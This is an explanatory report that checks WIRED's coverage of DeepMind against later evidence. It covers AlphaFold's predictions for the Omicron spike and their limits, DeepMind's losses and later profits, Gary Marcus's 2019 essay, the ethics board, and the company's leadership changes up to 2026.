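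Ford's predictions were right in their general direction. Mannar and colleagues found that serum from vaccinated people was on average 4.4 times less potent against Omicron than against the original strain. Five of the six individual antibodies they tested could no longer neutralise Omicron fully. None of the six was among Ford's four, so the results don't directly test his numbers, but they do suggest that his predictions from AlphaFold's structure were too mild. *Structural Analysis of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant Proteins*, another AlphaFold study, predicted more specifically that an antibody called S309 could still work, and S309 was the one antibody of the six that did.

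Simonite also reported that Omicron's changes appeared to help it bind human cells more strongly. It does bind more strongly than the original strain, but Mannar and colleagues measured about the same binding strength for Delta, the variant Omicron was replacing. Omicron's advantage over Delta therefore probably came more from escaping antibodies.

### The limits Simonite listed

Simonite warned that neither program was designed or validated for predicting the small changes that mutations cause. Ford's paper makes the same point about AlphaFold, and adds that the program would not be expected to show a protein completely unfolded even if a mutation had destabilised it. This is probably because a mutated protein has almost the same relatives as the original, so the grid of sequences hardly changes. AlphaFold 3 depends less on that grid, but there is little sign that it has overcome the problem.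 The main tests in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) measure accuracy for different kinds of molecules and complexes, not the effect of swapping one amino acid for another.

He also noted that the programs produce a single static shape. This matters for the spike because its receptor-binding domains move between a closed position and an open one that can bind to a cell. *Cryo-EM structure of a SARS-CoV-2 omicron spike protein ectodomain* (Ye, Liu and Li, 2022) found the original spike in a mixture of the two positions and Omicron's mostly in the open one. AlphaFold 3 builds each structure from random noise, so it can give several answers for the same protein, but these don't show how much time a real protein spends in each shape. For later Omicron variants, *AlphaFold2 Modeling and Molecular Dynamics Simulations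 of the Conformational Ensembles* (Raisinghani, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2024) combined AlphaFold 2 with simulations of the molecules' movement.

The training data is also still skewed, because laboratories measure the proteins that are easiest to measure. AlphaFold 3 learned from the same archive and is still less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. Some of its abilities began to decline during training, most likely because it had too few examples of the relevant kind, and DeepMind had to adjust how often it used each dataset.

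Simonite's remaining caveat was that AI had not "yet conquered" the structure of a spike bound to its human target. This was fair but left out some recent progress. Three months earlier, Evans, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer*, had described a version of AlphaFold trained on groups of proteins. DeepMind removed the 10-angstrom cap on errors between different chains so that the network would learn more from putting a whole protein in the wrong place. For pairs of different proteins, it predicted the interface at least roughly correctly in 67% of cases and with high accuracy in 23%. Lubin, Markosian and colleagues (2021), in *Structural models of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in complex with ACE2 receptor*, posted computed models of Omicron's spike bound to ACE2 eight days before Subramaniam's laboratory published its measurement.

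So software could already try to predict such structures, but not reliably. AlphaFold-Multimer looked for evidence of contact by pairing sequences from the same species, which should help much less with the spike and ACE2 because one comes from a virus and the other from a human. Evans and colleagues also noted that the program generally failed to predict how antibodies bind.

AlphaFold 3 has gone a long way towards removing this limit. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, calls it a substantial advance in scope because it can model proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. One of DeepMind's examples was a prediction of a common-cold coronavirus spike with antibodies attached, which scored 83 out of 100 on the measure used in CASP. The program was also much better than AlphaFold-Multimer at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. However,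 DeepMind got its published antibody results by running each program from 1,000 random starting points, instead of the usual five, and keeping the top-ranked answer. That is practical for one important antibody, but screening thousands this way would take a lot of computing.

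## DeepMind's finances and its place inside Google, 2014 to 2026

In an October 2017 story about AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned Go without human games, Simonite also reported on DeepMind's finances. He cited a company filing that showed a loss of £96 million and DeepMind's first revenues, of £40 million. All of the revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. He also mentioned that DeepMind's software was saving Google money on cooling its data centres.

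Other outlets reported larger losses from the accounts for the same year, 2016. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* put the loss at £123.5 million, and Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* put it at £126.6 million. These figures probably measure the loss at different stages. Quartz seems to have used the operating loss, since revenue of about £40 million minus expenses of £164 million leaves a loss of almost £124 million. Business Insider's figure is probably the loss before tax, which includes about £3 million more, most likely interest.

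Simonite's figure is about £31 million lower still, most likely because he used the loss after tax. A company that loses money can pass its losses to profitable companies in the same group, which then pay less tax and can compensate it. At Britain's 20% tax rate at the time, a loss of £126.6 million could reduce tax by about £25 million, and research credits could account for the rest of the difference.

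### Gary Marcus's essay

In August 2019 WIRED published "DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence" by Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who also ran an AI company, Robust.AI. The article is easy to mistake for Simonite's work because he was covering DeepMind for WIRED at the time.

*DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2019) gave losses of $154 million for 2016, $341 million for 2017 and $572 million for 2018. The 2016 figure is the pre-tax loss of £126.6 million converted at about $1.22 to the pound, which Mind Matters (2019) confirms by printing both amounts side by side. Business Insider converted the same loss at about $1.30 and got $164 million. At Marcus's rate, Simonite's £96 million would be $117 million, so the remaining difference between their figures is probably all tax.

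Lanxon (2019), in *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, put DeepMind's 2017 loss at £302.2 million, £20 million more than the pre-tax loss Business Insider reported. Tax may have added to the loss that year, or DeepMind may have restated the figure.

Marcus's main argument was that DeepMind had concentrated most of its research on one method, deep reinforcement learning, which it used for its Atari, Go and StarCraft programs. He called it "a kind of turbocharged memorization". A program that had mastered Breakout could do much worse if someone moved the paddle up by a few pixels. Programs trained this way also needed enormous amounts of practice. Marcus cited an estimate that training AlphaGo cost $35 million and used as much energy as 12,760 human brains running for three days.

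He accepted that this worked for Go, whose board and rules had not changed in 2,000 years, but he would not trust it in less predictable situations. He thought this limitation partly explained why DeepMind had found no large-scale commercial use for the method. Alphabet had invested about $2 billion in DeepMind, including the purchase price, and DeepMind's 2018 revenue was about $125 million.

DeepMind's research spending can be seen as an investment. The company counts the whole cost in the year it spends the money, so a large loss may simply mean that the benefits have yet to arrive. Hassabis had taken this position in a statement quoted by Business Insider, calling DeepMind's work a "long-term scientific mission" and saying it would keep investing.

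Marcus himself gave much of this reply. He pointed out that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, costs about $1 billion a year, and that $500 million a year was not a huge bet for a company with Alphabet's revenue. *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described this as a "seeming defense" that led into an indictment of the whole field. That description undersells his defense, because Marcus also wrote that nobody should count DeepMind out and that it was well placed to change direction.

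DeepMind did so the following year with AlphaFold 2, which learned from measured protein structures instead of from rewards. AlphaFold is the best evidence that the losses paid for something valuable, and it also supports Marcus's view that DeepMind needed other methods.

His forecast about reinforcement learning has been less accurate. He predicted that within ten years people would consider it overrated, and guessed that it would become a useful and widespread tool "but not a world-changer". He probably underestimated it, given how heavily laboratories now use it to train language models, although he did say it might give better results when combined with other methods.

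He wrote that even Alphabet might pull out if DeepMind's losses kept doubling, and noted that DeepMind had more than $1 billion of debt due within a year. Lanxon's report makes the debt look much less alarming, since DeepMind owed £883 million of the £1.04 billion to its own parent. The next year's loss was only 1.4% higher, according to Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020), and Google's Irish unit waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan.

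### From losses to profits

DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, as ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported. The table's figures up to 2020 come from press reports of the company's filings, and those for 2023 and 2024 come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*. The losses are before tax, and the profits for 2023 and 2024 are after tax.

| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Loss or profit (£ million) |
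|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | −127 |
| 2017 | 54 | −282 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 174 |

DeepMind's revenue tripled between 2019 and 2020, rising by £561 million, and its bottom line improved by £520 million. It therefore became profitable by bringing in more money, not by cutting costs. The company gave no specific reason for the increase. ITPro mentioned a suggestion of "creative accounting", but a more ordinary explanation is that Alphabet may have started paying DeepMind enough to cover its costs and leave a profit. Companies in the same group have to set prices for the work they do for each other, and tax authorities generally expect those prices to resemble what unrelated companies would charge.

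In 2024, DeepMind earned all of its £1.33 billion in revenue by doing research and development for other Alphabet companies, and its fees included a profit margin. If a laboratory spent £100 million in a year and its contract added 10%, it would charge £110 million and make a pre-tax profit of £10 million, regardless of what its researchers achieved.

The 2024 accounts show that such a profit depends little on sales. Revenue fell by 13%, but profit rose by more than half because administrative expenses fell even faster. Those expenses fell mainly because other Alphabet companies charged DeepMind less. DeepMind's fees exceeded its administrative expenses by about 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. Alphabet was both DeepMind's only customer and one of its main suppliers.

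Revenue of this kind shows that Alphabet was willing to pay for DeepMind's work. Some of the work was clearly useful, and a spokeswoman told Business Insider that the 2017 revenue mostly reflected jobs for Google such as cooling its servers and improving its voice assistant. But the fee does not measure the benefit. A £10 million fee would understate the value of software that saved Google £50 million on electricity, and overstate the value of software that saved it £2 million.

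The revenue also doesn't show what an outside customer would pay. For Alphabet as a whole the fees cancel out, because DeepMind's income is another Alphabet company's expense. AlphaFold 2, some of DeepMind's most valuable work, brought in no revenue because DeepMind released it for free. Simonite was right to specify where the £40 million came from, because readers might otherwise have thought DeepMind had started to find outside customers.

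DeepMind's profits since 2020 have not made up for its earlier losses. At the end of 2024 it still had an accumulated deficit of £559 million, partly because it paid its parent a £175 million dividend in 2023. A capital contribution of £1,115 million, presumably the loan that Google waived, more than covered the deficit.

### The ethics board and the independence talks

While Alphabet was paying for all this, DeepMind's founders were trying to limit its control over their work. The ethics board that Hassabis described to Simonite in 2014 was part of that effort. Hal Hodson's 2019 investigation for the magazine 1843 revealed a contract behind the board, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give it control of AGI if DeepMind ever built it. Simonite's profile had described a far smaller role for the board, considering "possible downsides".

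The board did not work as the founders had hoped. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 history of DeepMind, that the board's first meeting, in August 2015, ended in failure. Elon Musk, who had wanted to buy DeepMind, hosted the meeting and four months later helped found a rival laboratory, OpenAI. DeepMind's leaders then began negotiating with Google for independence. The talks lasted for years, until Google ended them in 2021 without granting it.

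In Simonite's March 2016 article, Hassabis said he would probably name the board's members soon, but the board's first meeting had failed seven months earlier. He may have meant a new group that he hoped would do better, but readers would not have known that the original plan was in trouble.

Simonite's articles did not report the agreement, the failed meeting or the negotiations. All three were confidential, and there is no sign that he knew about them or could have found out. But anyone who relies only on his articles today would get the impression that Google had accepted outside oversight of DeepMind and that the only open question was who sat on the board.

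DeepMind's finances help explain why independence was hard to get. By the end of 2018 it was losing £470 million a year and owed its parent £883 million. Its revenue also came from Alphabet, so to leave, it would have needed other funding for nearly everything it did.

By 2024, DeepMind had little independence left as a legal company. Neither of its two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, was a founder, and other Alphabet companies employed all its staff. It was profitable but still relied on Google's written promise of financial support.

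### The merger and the changes of 2026

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. In a note to employees about the merger, Hassabis wrote that the new unit needed "greater speed" and simpler decision-making, and would work closely with Google's product teams (Google DeepMind, 2023). After years of seeking more independence from Google, DeepMind was now responsible for much of Google's most important technology.

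The note also announced a new board, very different from the 2014 one. This scientific board, with members from inside the organisation, would oversee the unit's research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lead researchers on the Atari program, was to run it.

Hassabis also recalled that when DeepMind started in 2010, "many people" thought general AI was decades away. He himself was still saying it was "many decades off" in 2015.

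The merger makes the accounts harder to interpret. They cover only one British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, whose directors wrote that combining the teams had no effect on its operations. Google DeepMind is a larger organisation within Google, so the £174 million is not Google DeepMind's profit, and the accounts could exclude most of the cost of developing Gemini.

In June 2025 Google made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect, a new position reporting directly to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), he also remained DeepMind's chief technology officer under Hassabis and was to move from London to California.

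A year later Google began losing some of its best-known researchers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. On 5 August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop. Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on AlphaStar and AlphaFold, left with him, as did Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le.

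Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same day. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, the titles now listed for him on Google's *Featured authors* page. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini.

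In a note quoted in eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026), Hassabis explained the move by writing that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted to concentrate on "the big picture". The note also praised Google's "great progress" on new models and named Gemini 4, which was still unreleased. But Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch and was months behind schedule. Five days later, Nolan (2026) blamed the upheaval on the problems named in the title of *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Alphabet's shares closed about 4% lower on the day of the announcement.

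In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers thought the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Kavukcuoglu's 2025 promotion makes that believable, and makes it less likely that Hassabis stepped down only because of a bad summer, although the delays may have affected the timing.

Peers's argument overlooks the fact that DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive, a position it had kept since before the sale. Kavukcuoglu leads it as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai.

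Dean, by contrast, left with some of the freedom that DeepMind's founders had wanted. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders, and it plans to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean told the New York Times that being outside a public company would let his team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing power, so Discovery Loop will still partly depend on it.
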